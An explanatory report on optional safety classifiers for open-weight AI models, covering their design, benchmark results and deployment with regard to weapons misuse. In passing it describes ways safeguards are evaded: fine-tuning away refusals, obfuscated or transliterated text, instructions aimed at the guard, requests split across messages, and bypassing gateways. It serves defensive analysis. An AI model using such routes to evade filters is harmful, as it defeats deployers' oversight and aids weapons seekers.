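# Optional safety classifiers for open-weight AI models and their value against weapons misuse

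## What a guard model is and why it is separate from the model it protects

A guard model is a classifier, usually a language model itself, that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe under some policy. It is a separate piece of software that works beside the main model, which answers the user. Meta, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and Mistral, among others, publish guard models that anyone can download.

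Many of the main models are also open-weight. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model writes. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish "open-weight" from "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and training code. They also stress that a release cannot be undone, since a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall the copies of an open one.

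Developers who want a model to withhold dangerous help can put the safeguard inside the main model or outside it. Refusal training puts it inside by training the main model to decline harmful requests. The resulting behaviour is stored in the weights, so it is copied along with them. However, according to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, and Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained specifically to disable their safeguards.

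A guard model sits outside the main model and screens the prompt before the main model answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both. The two checks can give different results. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is not. If a user instead asks for help with a theft and the main model declines, the prompt is unsafe but the answer is safe.

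### Closed services and downloaded weights

On a closed service, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can run a classifier on every query, and the user has no say in this. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company uses classifiers for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out content related to these subjects, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed taxonomy to determine how the system should respond. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

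The classifier is also only one of several controls available to a closed deployer. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an August 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, adds that a closed deployer controls every point of access and can enforce rules of use. The deployer can also reverse a release. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote.

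When model weights are downloaded, the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model, decides whether to use a guard. The deployer may be a company, an app maker, a private user, or an inference provider (a firm that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access to them). Nothing in the main model's weights calls a guard, so a deployer who wants one has to obtain it, run it and act on its labels. Casper and colleagues therefore describe external filters as very valuable to release with an open-weight model but trivial to disable. The developer usually cannot find out whether a deployer is using a guard because, as the UK AI Security Institute wrote in July 2026, copies run on private systems beyond monitoring.

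### Releases since 2023

Meta published Llama Guard on 13 December 2023. Inan and colleagues had found that the tools websites used to moderate posts were a poor fit for chatbots. Those tools did not distinguish what a user asks from what an AI supplies, each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could reach them only through a company's online interface. So the team tuned the smallest Llama 2 model on 13,997 annotated prompts and answers, sorted into six categories of harm. Other developers soon followed the design. The years and sizes in the table come from the developers' announcements, from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that lists the guards it tested, and from *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), which compares 14 guards.

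| Released | Guard model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Llama Guard | Meta | 7 |
| 2024 | Llama Guard 2 and 3 | Meta | 8 (also 1, for Llama Guard 3) |
| 2024 | ShieldGemma | Google | 2 and 9 |
| 2024 | WildGuard | Han and colleagues | 7 |
| 2024 | Granite Guardian | IBM | 8 |
| 2025 | Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 4 |
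| October 2025 | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 and 120 |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 |
| August 2026 | Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 |

The list is not complete. *TRACE* includes two further guards from 2026, Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard, which explain their verdicts.

The biggest change over these years has been in who writes the rules. Developers train a fixed-taxonomy guard, such as Llama Guard 4, on a set list of harm categories. A policy-adaptive guard, such as gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, applies a policy that the deployer writes and supplies at the time of use. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety can work either way. The distinction is not always clear. Inan and colleagues reported some success in giving even the first Llama Guard a new policy without retraining, while *TRACE* marks the whole Llama Guard line as unable to take custom categories.

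### Why developers publish guards separately

Developers mainly argue that different products need different rules. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same text can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. OpenAI gives the example of a rule for finding posts about cheating on a video-game forum, which would be useless almost anywhere else. If the developer built one policy into the main model, every deployer would have to accept it or retrain the model.

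This argument works well for insults, sexual content and medical advice. It works less well for weapons, because hardly any product has a reason to explain how to make a nerve agent. It still applies somewhat, because a vaccine laboratory needs help with viruses that a homework app can refuse without loss, and a single strict filter for both would hinder the laboratory.

Another reason to keep the guard separate is that running a second model adds costs. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest Llama 2 partly to keep those costs down, and Mistral advertises that Shieldstral fits on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that guards usually have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take seconds to run on an ordinary processor. OpenAI concedes that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too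 much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform, so it uses less demanding classifiers to select what gpt-oss-safeguard checks. A separate guard lets each deployer decide whether the protection justifies the extra computing power, and a hobbyist with one graphics card may well use all of it for the main model.

A separate guard also gives developers a choice. Meta released the weights of its guard so that researchers could work without paid interfaces and adapt it to their own needs. OpenAI writes that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the conclusions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which makes clear that it is an optional tool, not a condition of using OpenAI's models.

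### CBRN hazards, novices and experts

The concern with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is uplift, the help an AI gives a person towards such a weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measures this against what the same person could achieve with other public sources, such as a search engine or the open literature, so a model that repeats an encyclopaedia provides no uplift.

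Novice uplift is help to someone without training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting uplift tests, gives the example of a small group with at most an undergraduate degree in a science or technical subject and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens or toxins that the US government controls most strictly. According to the standard, such people mainly lack practical laboratory skills. Expert uplift is help to someone already trained who wants to solve a hard technical problem. Many people fall between the two. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they ask more precise questions and can tell a good answer from a bad one, though many of them would still count as novices under the definition in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. The difference matters for a guard model because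 a beginner is more likely to name the weapon, whereas a trained person's question may read like an ordinary laboratory question.

It is unclear how much models help people who want to build weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites two studies on the question. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically non-significant advantage over the internet alone. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, attack plans made with and without a language model did not differ significantly. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers have since added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

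Newer trials have not filled the gap in the evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the developer asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3, and an expert scored the plans. The developer concluded that neither model gave material uplift. But the trial covered one pathogen, involved no laboratory work, and had few participants and one marked outlier, so it is weak evidence of no effect. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a common numerical danger threshold for biology but gave up for lack of evidence.

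### How to measure a guard model

Suppose a tester gives a guard 100 hazardous items and 100 harmless ones, and it flags 80 of the hazardous items and 10 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is the share of hazardous items that the guard flags. If it flags 80 of 100, recall is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. If it flags 10 of 100, the rate is 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous, here 80 of 90, or 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 2 × 0.80 × 0.89 / (0.80 + 0.89), or 84%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hazardous items that the guard flags and the share of harmless items that it does not flag, (80% + 90%) / 2, or 85%.

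Precision and F1 depend on the share of prompts that are hazardous, so they can mislead when hazards are rare. If the same guard screens 10,000 prompts of which only 10 are hazardous, it still catches 8 of them but also flags 999 harmless prompts. Its precision falls from 89% to under 1%, even though its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged.

Many guards return a score instead of a label, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which an item counts as unsafe. A lower threshold catches more hazards but also blocks more harmless items. Ranking AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

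None of these numbers is enough on its own to choose a guard. Harsh and colleagues ranked 14 guards by recall on 79,331 prompts, and Alibaba's came first with 84%, against 25% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. But their confusion tables imply that Alibaba's guard also flagged about 46% of the items labelled safe, compared with about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Alibaba's lead also depends on the testers' decision to count its guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the guard's recall would have dropped to 47%.

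The harmless items matter as much as the hazardous ones. All the harmless items in this benchmark came from one collection of toxic and near-toxic text, which the testers divided into safe and unsafe by choosing a cutoff score. The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists false-positive rates from 0.1% to 6%, but its harmless items came from general-purpose tests of image understanding, which contain little that a guard is likely to flag. Neither set provides much evidence about weapons. Harsh and colleagues removed the terrorism and weapons items from their data before they began, and a false-positive rate on everyday images cannot show how often the same guard would block a working virologist's requests.

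## How a guard model reaches a verdict

Most guard models are language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens more likely to come next. A developer trains a guard by adjusting its weights until the right label is the most likely continuation of a prompt containing the content being checked. Guards differ mainly in what else the prompt contains and how much text they generate before the label.

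### Fixed taxonomies: Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the prompt for Llama Guard 4. The prompt first gives the task, which is to check the messages of either the user or the AI for unsafe content. It then lists 14 categories of harm, coded from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of code interpreters). The conversation comes next, followed by an instruction to assess only the last message from the chosen side. The first line of the guard's reply is "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is unsafe, a second line gives the codes of the categories. A request for help with making nerve gas should produce "unsafe" and then S9, the code for indiscriminate weapons.

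A deployer who wants to check both the user's message and the AI's answer has to run the guard twice. The prompt for checking the message must leave out the answer. The prompt for checking the answer must include both, because an answer like "About two grams should be enough" could be about yeast or about poison.

Llama Guard 4's category list is text in the prompt, so a deployer can rewrite the descriptions or add categories using a template Meta provides. But Meta trained the model on its own list, and editing the prompt does not change the weights, so Llama Guard 4 still counts as a fixed-taxonomy guard.

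Alibaba's Qwen3Guard works much the same way. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and has nine categories. One of these, for attempts to override the main model's instructions, applies only to prompts. When the guard checks an answer, it also reports whether the main model refused. A separate streaming version has an extra classification layer that labels each token as the main model produces it, so a deployer can stop an answer before it is finished.

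The team trained the main version on 1.19 million prompts and answers, many of them written by language models. To cover explosives, for example, they gave a model keywords such as "TNT" and "black powder" and had it write prompts around them. They also paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat "how to make" as unsafe. Other Qwen models then labelled the data by vote, so the guard mostly learned from the judgements of other AI models. Those labels reached an F1 above 90% on a small set that people had also labelled.

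### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard can also return a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the deployer's rules. The team had too few examples of this content, so they derived the label from disagreement between guards. The balance of safe and unsafe training examples changes how strict a guard becomes, so they split the data into two halves and used different balances to train a strict guard and a lenient guard on each half. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked an item as controversial if the two guards disagreed. The report is inconsistent about which balance makes a guard strict, but the method only needs two guards that differ in strictness. The label therefore marks items near the boundary between two versions of the same guard, and no person judged whether those items were debatable.

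The deployer chooses whether to count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The choice has a large effect on F1 scores, and the better mode depends on the test. On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the 8-billion-parameter guard scores 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, it scores 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode.

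The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this guard a headline average F1 of 90.0% on seven sets of English prompts, but it uses whichever mode did better on each set. A deployer has to choose a mode before knowing the right answers. Using either mode for all seven sets gives an average of about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard-Qwen, a competing guard with 7 billion parameters.

### Reasoning over a written policy: gpt-oss-safeguard

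As OpenAI explains, developers train most earlier classifiers on thousands of labelled examples, without giving them the policy itself. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes the examples labelled as violations from the rest. If the policy changes, someone has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the content as input. OpenAI developed this approach for its internal Safety Reasoner, which it trained on labelling tasks by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

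OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends a policy in four parts:

- instructions on the task and the form of the answer
- definitions of key terms
- criteria for what violates the policy and what does not
- short examples close to the boundary, from both sides

A sample policy for teenagers, for example, allows someone to ask why a viral challenge involving an overdose of allergy medicine is dangerous, but prohibits urging a friend to try it. A filter that searched for the name of the challenge would treat both messages alike.

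The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" because they imply exceptions without defining them. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) as the best length for a policy, although the model can handle about 10,000 tokens. A deployer can also put several policies into one prompt, but this slightly reduces accuracy.

The model writes its reasoning in a separate channel before it gives a label. The deployer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium (the default) or high. Low effort is faster and suits simple cases, while high effort lets the model compare more parts of the policy. The final output can be a single digit, a category code, or a verdict with a short rationale. OpenAI recommends asking for the rationale when accuracy matters more than speed, because the model then reasons more carefully.

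This design takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate all of its reasoning before it reaches the label. Human reviewers can check the reasoning, but it is not a reliable account of why the model chose a label. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that do not match the policy in the prompt.

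OpenAI tested both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard by giving them several policies at once and counting an item as right only if the guard gave the correct label under every policy. The 120-billion-parameter version was right on 46.3% of items and the 20-billion version on 43.6%. This scoring can produce a low figure even for a guard that is usually right. A guard that was right 90% of the time on each of eight unrelated policies would get all eight right only 43% of the time. On the same test, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 reasoning model scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released, scored 52.2%. On OpenAI's public moderation set, which needs only one verdict per item, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard have an F1 of 82.9%.

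The flexibility can also reduce accuracy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for complex risks. Few deployers, however, could collect that many expert-labelled examples about weapons.

A user who suspects that a guard is present could write a prompt that contains instructions for the guard as well as a request for the main model. The guard receives its policy in the system message, which has priority, and the content to classify in the user message. In another test, OpenAI tried to make the model write "access granted" through a user message, against the instructions in the system message. The 20-billion-parameter guard resisted in 51% of cases, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size. OpenAI ran this test on the guard as a chatbot, which is not its intended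 use, so the figure is only indirect evidence.

### One-token scoring: Shieldstral

Shieldstral also applies a policy that the deployer writes, but it answers with a single token. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, Mistral's paper on the guard, treat moderation as a yes-or-no question about a piece of content. A fixed system message tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The deployer then fills in three fields:

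- The instruction describes the setting and how strict to be, for example that the model is a strict moderator with a low tolerance.
- The query asks one question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?"
- The document is the content itself, which can be a prompt, an answer, both together, or an image.

The model processes all this once and computes a number for every possible next token. Shieldstral ignores all of these except the numbers for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

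s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is 0.4. Then exp(1.2) is 3.32 and exp(0.4) is 1.49, so s = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49) = 0.69. A deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this content, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would let it through.

The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers, since the formula is equivalent to s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))). If the numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. In the example the difference is 0.8, and a score of 0.8 would require a difference of about 1.39. The code in Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, can use log-probabilities in place of the raw numbers because the conversion subtracts the same amount from each, which leaves the difference unchanged.

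A score of 0.69 measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" for this wording of the question. It does not mean that the content has a 69% chance of being dangerous. Mistral used a threshold of 0.5 in its tests. Deployers can try other values on examples from their own product, and can also reword the instruction to make the guard stricter.

The design is fast, but each call produces only one verdict. Mistral recommends a separate query for each policy, so getting separate verdicts on ten policies requires ten runs. A deployer can instead list all the categories in one instruction and ask whether the content is unsafe, but the score will not show which category applied. The guard also gives no reason that a reviewer could examine.

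### How Mistral trained Shieldstral

Mistral started from Ministral-3B, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on about 54.1 million samples. Public text datasets supplied 45.2 million, another 4.5 million involved images, and a language model wrote the remaining 4.4 million. The public datasets had different categories and definitions of unsafe content, so Calvi and colleagues converted them into the same three fields and recorded each dataset's strictness in the instruction. They also checked the original labels with a language model and removed samples whose labels failed the check.

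If every harmful text in the training data came with the question "Is this unsafe?", a model could learn to spot harmful text in general and ignore the details of the question. To prevent this, the team paired the same text with different questions. A text that promotes violence appears once with a question about violence and the answer "yes", and again with a question about some other harm and the answer "no".

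The 4.4 million synthetic samples, which the team calls contrastive, apply the same idea to closely related categories. A language model received a safe text and two such categories, rewrote the text to fit the first but not the second, and wrote a question about each category. The rewritten text served as a "yes" example for the first question and a "no" example for the second. The team did this for a tree of categories with 73 at the lowest level.

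Finally, Mistral merged three versions of the model by interpolating between their weights, which requires no further training. The version trained on public data and rewrites had a coefficient of 0.6, the version trained on public data alone 0.3, and Ministral's ordinary instruction-following version 0.1.

The team built a test to measure the effect of each step, using a different set of categories. Each question came with texts that matched it and texts that described a related harm instead.

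| Version of the model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3B, no safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Trained on public data and rewrites | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The untrained model scored 0% because it never answered "yes". Training on public data alone produced a guard that was usually right when it flagged a text but missed over half of the matching texts. The rewrites raised F1 to 84.4%, mostly by making the guard flag far more texts. Judging from the figures, it also flagged about half of the non-matching texts, up from less than a tenth. Merging reduced this to roughly one in eight but lowered recall somewhat, and F1 alone would not show most of these changes.

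These results come from a validation set written by the same language models that wrote the training rewrites, so some of the gain from the rewrites may come from familiarity with those models' style. Calvi and colleagues avoided this problem in the final test set by using other language models to write it. On that set, the merged guard reached 91.3%, behind gpt-oss-safeguard-20B at 94.1%. A model that reasons therefore still has an advantage with unfamiliar policies, though a fairly small one given the extra computing power it needs.

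### Two evaluations that seem to disagree

Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B both have an average F1 of 84.9% on general safety benchmarks for text. But their scores differ on individual benchmarks. According to *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Shieldstral leads by 12 points on the answers in Aegis 2.0, while gpt-oss-safeguard leads by almost 14 points on the prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic text.

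The comparison of 14 guards by Harsh and colleagues seems to contradict this. Alibaba's guard did best, with a recall of 84%, but Llama Guard 4 missed 67% of the unsafe items, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B missed 75% and had an F1 of only 38%. The comparison did not include Shieldstral.

Part of the explanation is that about 85% of the samples come from one collection, RealToxicityPrompts. Results on the other sources are quite different, as the table of recall by source shows.

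| Source | Unsafe items | Qwen3Guard 4B | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 100% | 92% | 81% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 55% | 93% | 83% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 95% | 63% | 36% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 80% | 22% | 20% |

Of the four sources, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are the closest to a request for help with a weapon, because they consist of requests that a main model should refuse. On StrongREJECT, the guards' ranking reverses, and the guard with the best overall recall misses almost half of the items. HarmBench is the only one of the four that Mistral also used to test prompts, and there the two evaluations roughly agree. Llama Guard 4 has F1 scores of 96% and 98%, and gpt-oss-safeguard has 89% and 95%. Even these scores make the guards look better than they are, because HarmBench contains no harmless requests and a guard that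 flagged everything would score 100%.

The labels in RealToxicityPrompts are also a problem. Each text consists of a prompt and its continuation, both scored for toxicity by an automated tool. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two scores and labelled the item unsafe if the average was above 0.5 for any type of toxicity, but they showed the guards only the prompt. A mild prompt scored 0.2 and a toxic continuation scored 0.9 would average 0.55, so a guard that correctly passed the prompt would be counted as missing an unsafe item. Borderline labels cannot fully explain the misses, though. Even among the texts that averaged above 0.7, the published figures imply that Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard each caught fewer than 30%.

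For Llama Guard 4, a difference in policy explains much of the rest. Meta's 14 categories do not include profanity or general harassment, and the guard flagged only 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment. It flagged 81% of the violent content and 82% of the content about suicide and self-harm, which its categories cover. Without RealToxicityPrompts, its recall roughly doubles to 64%. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also finds Llama Guard 4 weak on toxic text, with an F1 of 38% on the English prompts in RTP-LX. But missed profanity may not matter to a deployer who wants to block weapons requests.

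gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to explain. Harsh and colleagues gave it a policy for each of their categories, so it cannot have missed violence because its policy left violence out, and yet it flagged only 37% of the violent content. Removing RealToxicityPrompts raises its recall only from 25% to 37%, because it also did badly on BeaverTails. Mistral found an F1 of 84% for the same guard on BeaverTails, but Mistral used that dataset to test answers, while Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts. If the human annotators labelled a question together with its answer, the guard saw only half of what they had judged.

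The settings differed as well. Mistral ran gpt-oss-safeguard at high reasoning effort, while Harsh and colleagues wrote their own policies and used default configurations, which for this guard normally means medium effort. The guard can probably recognise toxic text, since Mistral measured an F1 of 84% on the prompts in RTP-LX, which expands RealToxicityPrompts into other languages. More likely, the policy wording, the labels and the reasoning effort all played a part. Measuring how much each contributed would require running the same items under both teams' settings.

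Neither evaluation is neutral. Mistral was testing its own product. It kept the test samples out of the training data, but it had trained Shieldstral to match the labelling standards of many public safety datasets. Harsh and colleagues treated recall as the main measure, which favours guards that flag a lot.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* found that safety benchmarks differ in what they label unsafe. WildGuard, for instance, agrees well with the labels in Aegis but flags too much on OpenAI's moderation set. Benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about answers. The report suggests this is because some dataset builders let a doubtful prompt pass, since the main model may still answer it safely, while others want to stop it before it reaches the main model. Deployers should therefore expect the ranking of guards to change with the policy.

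### Long documents, obfuscated text and other languages

Among other weaknesses, Mistral reports in *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* that the guard can be less reliable on very long documents. Shieldstral can in principle process about 256,000 tokens, but Mistral trained it on inputs of at most 32,000 and recommends staying within that limit. A deployer who screens scientific papers or long conversations may have to split them, and the guard could then miss a hazard that is apparent only when the parts are read together.

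Obfuscated text is another weakness. Mistral gives the examples of encoded text and text transliterated into another script. The model card does not measure how much accuracy falls. Users can disguise text this way without technical skill, and the disguise works against the guard whenever the main model can still decode the request.

There are far more data on languages. Calvi and colleagues measured F1 on prompts from two multilingual benchmarks, and the table gives their results for four guards. For Qwen3Guard they averaged the strict and loose modes.

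| Guard | English | Arabic | Indonesian | Less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 52% | 43% | 48% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86% | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 88% | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| Shieldstral | 91% | 78% | 56% | 69% |

Shieldstral is the best of the four in English but drops by 36 points in Indonesian, which is not among the 12 languages Mistral lists as supported. It also drops by 14 points in Arabic, which is on the list. Qwen3Guard drops by 21 points in Indonesian even though Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves testing in other languages to deployers.

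The gap is much smaller when the guards check answers. Shieldstral has an F1 of 94% on Indonesian answers and 88% on English ones. The two figures come from different test items, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a deployer with many users outside the major languages should check answers as well as prompts.

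## How a guard model is connected to a model, and how it is left out

A guard model only produces a label or a score. Other software has to send it the text, read the result and block whatever the deployer does not allow. This software is usually the application the user sees, or a gateway between the application and the main model.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs a chemistry tutor for schools on an open-weight model and checks both prompts and answers. A student's question then goes through five steps:

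1. The application receives the question and does not yet pass it to the main model.
2. The application sends the question to the guard along with the policy, and gets back a label or a score.
3. If the question is unsafe, the application shows a refusal message and the main model never runs. Otherwise the application forwards the question.
4. The main model writes an answer and returns it to the application.
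5. The application sends the question and answer to the guard. It shows the student the answer if the guard labels it safe, and a refusal message if not.

The application's code determines whether steps 2 and 5 happen. The main model receives the same question whether or not a guard has checked it, and works normally if the application skips both checks.

Developers also have to write the code that blocks flagged content. *Content moderation*, a guide for Koog, a framework for building AI applications, gives an example that sends the prompt "I want to build a bomb" to a moderation model. The code then has one branch for harmful prompts, where a comment suggests rejecting the prompt, and another that carries on as normal. Mistral's sample code for Shieldstral prints the score and whether it is above the threshold, and leaves the developer to write any code that acts on the result.

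A gateway saves each application's developer this work. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* describes a proxy that can send every request and response to an outside safety service before the user sees anything. In Open Data Hub's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails*, the checks run on separate "detector" servers, and the operator must create another program, the orchestrator, to use them. One gateway can cover many applications, but it checks only the traffic that passes through it. Users who can reach the main model's server directly can get unchecked answers.

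### What serving software runs by default

Serving software sits between the application and the weights, where it loads the model and answers requests. Every deployer needs some program of this kind, so it would be a natural place for a default guard. But the documentation for four common serving programs does not indicate that any of them runs a guard unless the deployer sets one up.

The clearest case is vLLM, which companies use to serve models to many users at once. vLLM's *Security* guide covers networks, access keys, plug-ins and limits on file sizes. By default, the server rejects a remote media file above 256 megabytes and a request for more than 16,384 separate outputs. These limits protect the server from overload, but the guide describes no check on what a prompt or an answer means. It recommends putting vLLM behind a proxy that exposes only selected endpoints, because some other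 endpoints run the model without requiring an access key. A deployer who puts a guard in the proxy also needs this setup so that all traffic passes through the guard.

llama.cpp is popular for running models on personal computers. The manual page in the Linux distribution Debian, Debian's *llama-server*, lists options for loading the main model, a small draft model that speeds it up, and a projector, which is a file that lets the model process images. None of these options loads a guard. When a user downloads a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, the server also fetches the projector automatically if there is one. It would therefore be technically simple to fetch a guard in the same way. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* advises operators to filter untrusted inputs themselves, though mainly to stop text that hijacks the model's instructions.

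The evidence for Ollama and Transformers is less direct. It comes from instructions for adding a guard, which developers would not need if the software already ran one. Ollama is a program for downloading and running models locally. According to Ollama's *Llama Guard 3*, the guard is a separate model with its own start command, and a developer who wants to check another model's answers has to send them to it. Transformers is Hugging Face's programming library. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* uses it to load the guard, then defines additional functions to build each request and calculate the score.

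Safety toolkits also need setting up. In Red Hat's *Integrating Llama Guardrails for Content Safety with Llama Stack*, the developer loads Llama Guard in Ollama and keeps it in memory for 60 minutes. They then register it with Llama Stack, a toolkit for building applications, and configure it as a "shield".

### Leaving the guard out entirely

A deployer who downloads and runs only the main model therefore has an unguarded system without removing anything or changing a setting. Mistral does not offer Shieldstral as a hosted service, so to use it, a deployer has to download about 7 gigabytes of weights, run a second model and write the code that calls it. Many deployers who run only the main model may not know that a guard exists.

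Refusals, by contrast, are trained into the model that people download, and removing them requires altering its weights. Clever prompts can sometimes get past refusals, but the refusals stay in place for everyone else.

The difference is smaller in practice because one person can alter the weights and share the result. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models published since their release. Someone looking for a model that does not refuse can download one of these as easily as the original. Refusal training therefore mostly affects people who use the original version, and an optional guard affects only people whose deployer chose to add it.

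Memory is one reason a deployer might leave out a guard. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* states that the guard fits in 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Mistral says it needs about 8 gigabytes when run in Transformers. These figures are compatible because the weights alone take up about 7 gigabytes, and long inputs or many simultaneous requests need more.

A hobbyist's graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a main model of at most 12 billion parameters at the usual two bytes per parameter. If the guard takes 8 gigabytes, the limit falls to 8 billion, and working memory lowers both figures further. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, would fill the card by itself. Storing the weights at lower precision takes less memory but lowers quality somewhat, and Ollama offers a version of Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion parameters. Even so, running a guard on a small machine usually requires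 a smaller or slower main model.

### Partial omission

A deployer can also run a guard and still leave much of the traffic unchecked, most simply by checking only one side of the conversation. Mistral's hosted service lets customers set moderation rules in their requests, but according to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, these custom guardrails check only inputs. Redpanda's *ollama_moderation* describes an add-on for a data-processing tool. The add-on checks only answers, so the deployer needs another component to check prompts.

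Suppose each check catches 80% of hazardous exchanges and their errors are independent. Only 4% of hazardous exchanges would get past both checks, compared with 20% past one. The real benefit of a second check is probably smaller, because the same guard may misclassify a question and its answer for the same reason. A second check would also increase the share of harmless exchanges wrongly flagged, from 10% to 19% if each check flags 10% and their errors are independent. A deployer with many complaints about blocked questions has a reason to drop one of the checks.

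Even when a guard checks both the user's messages and the model's answers, it may not check the whole conversation. Mistral notes that deployers typically check the last user message and, where relevant, the answer. This saves computing power, but a user could spread a request over several messages that each look harmless, and the guard cannot identify the request without the earlier ones.

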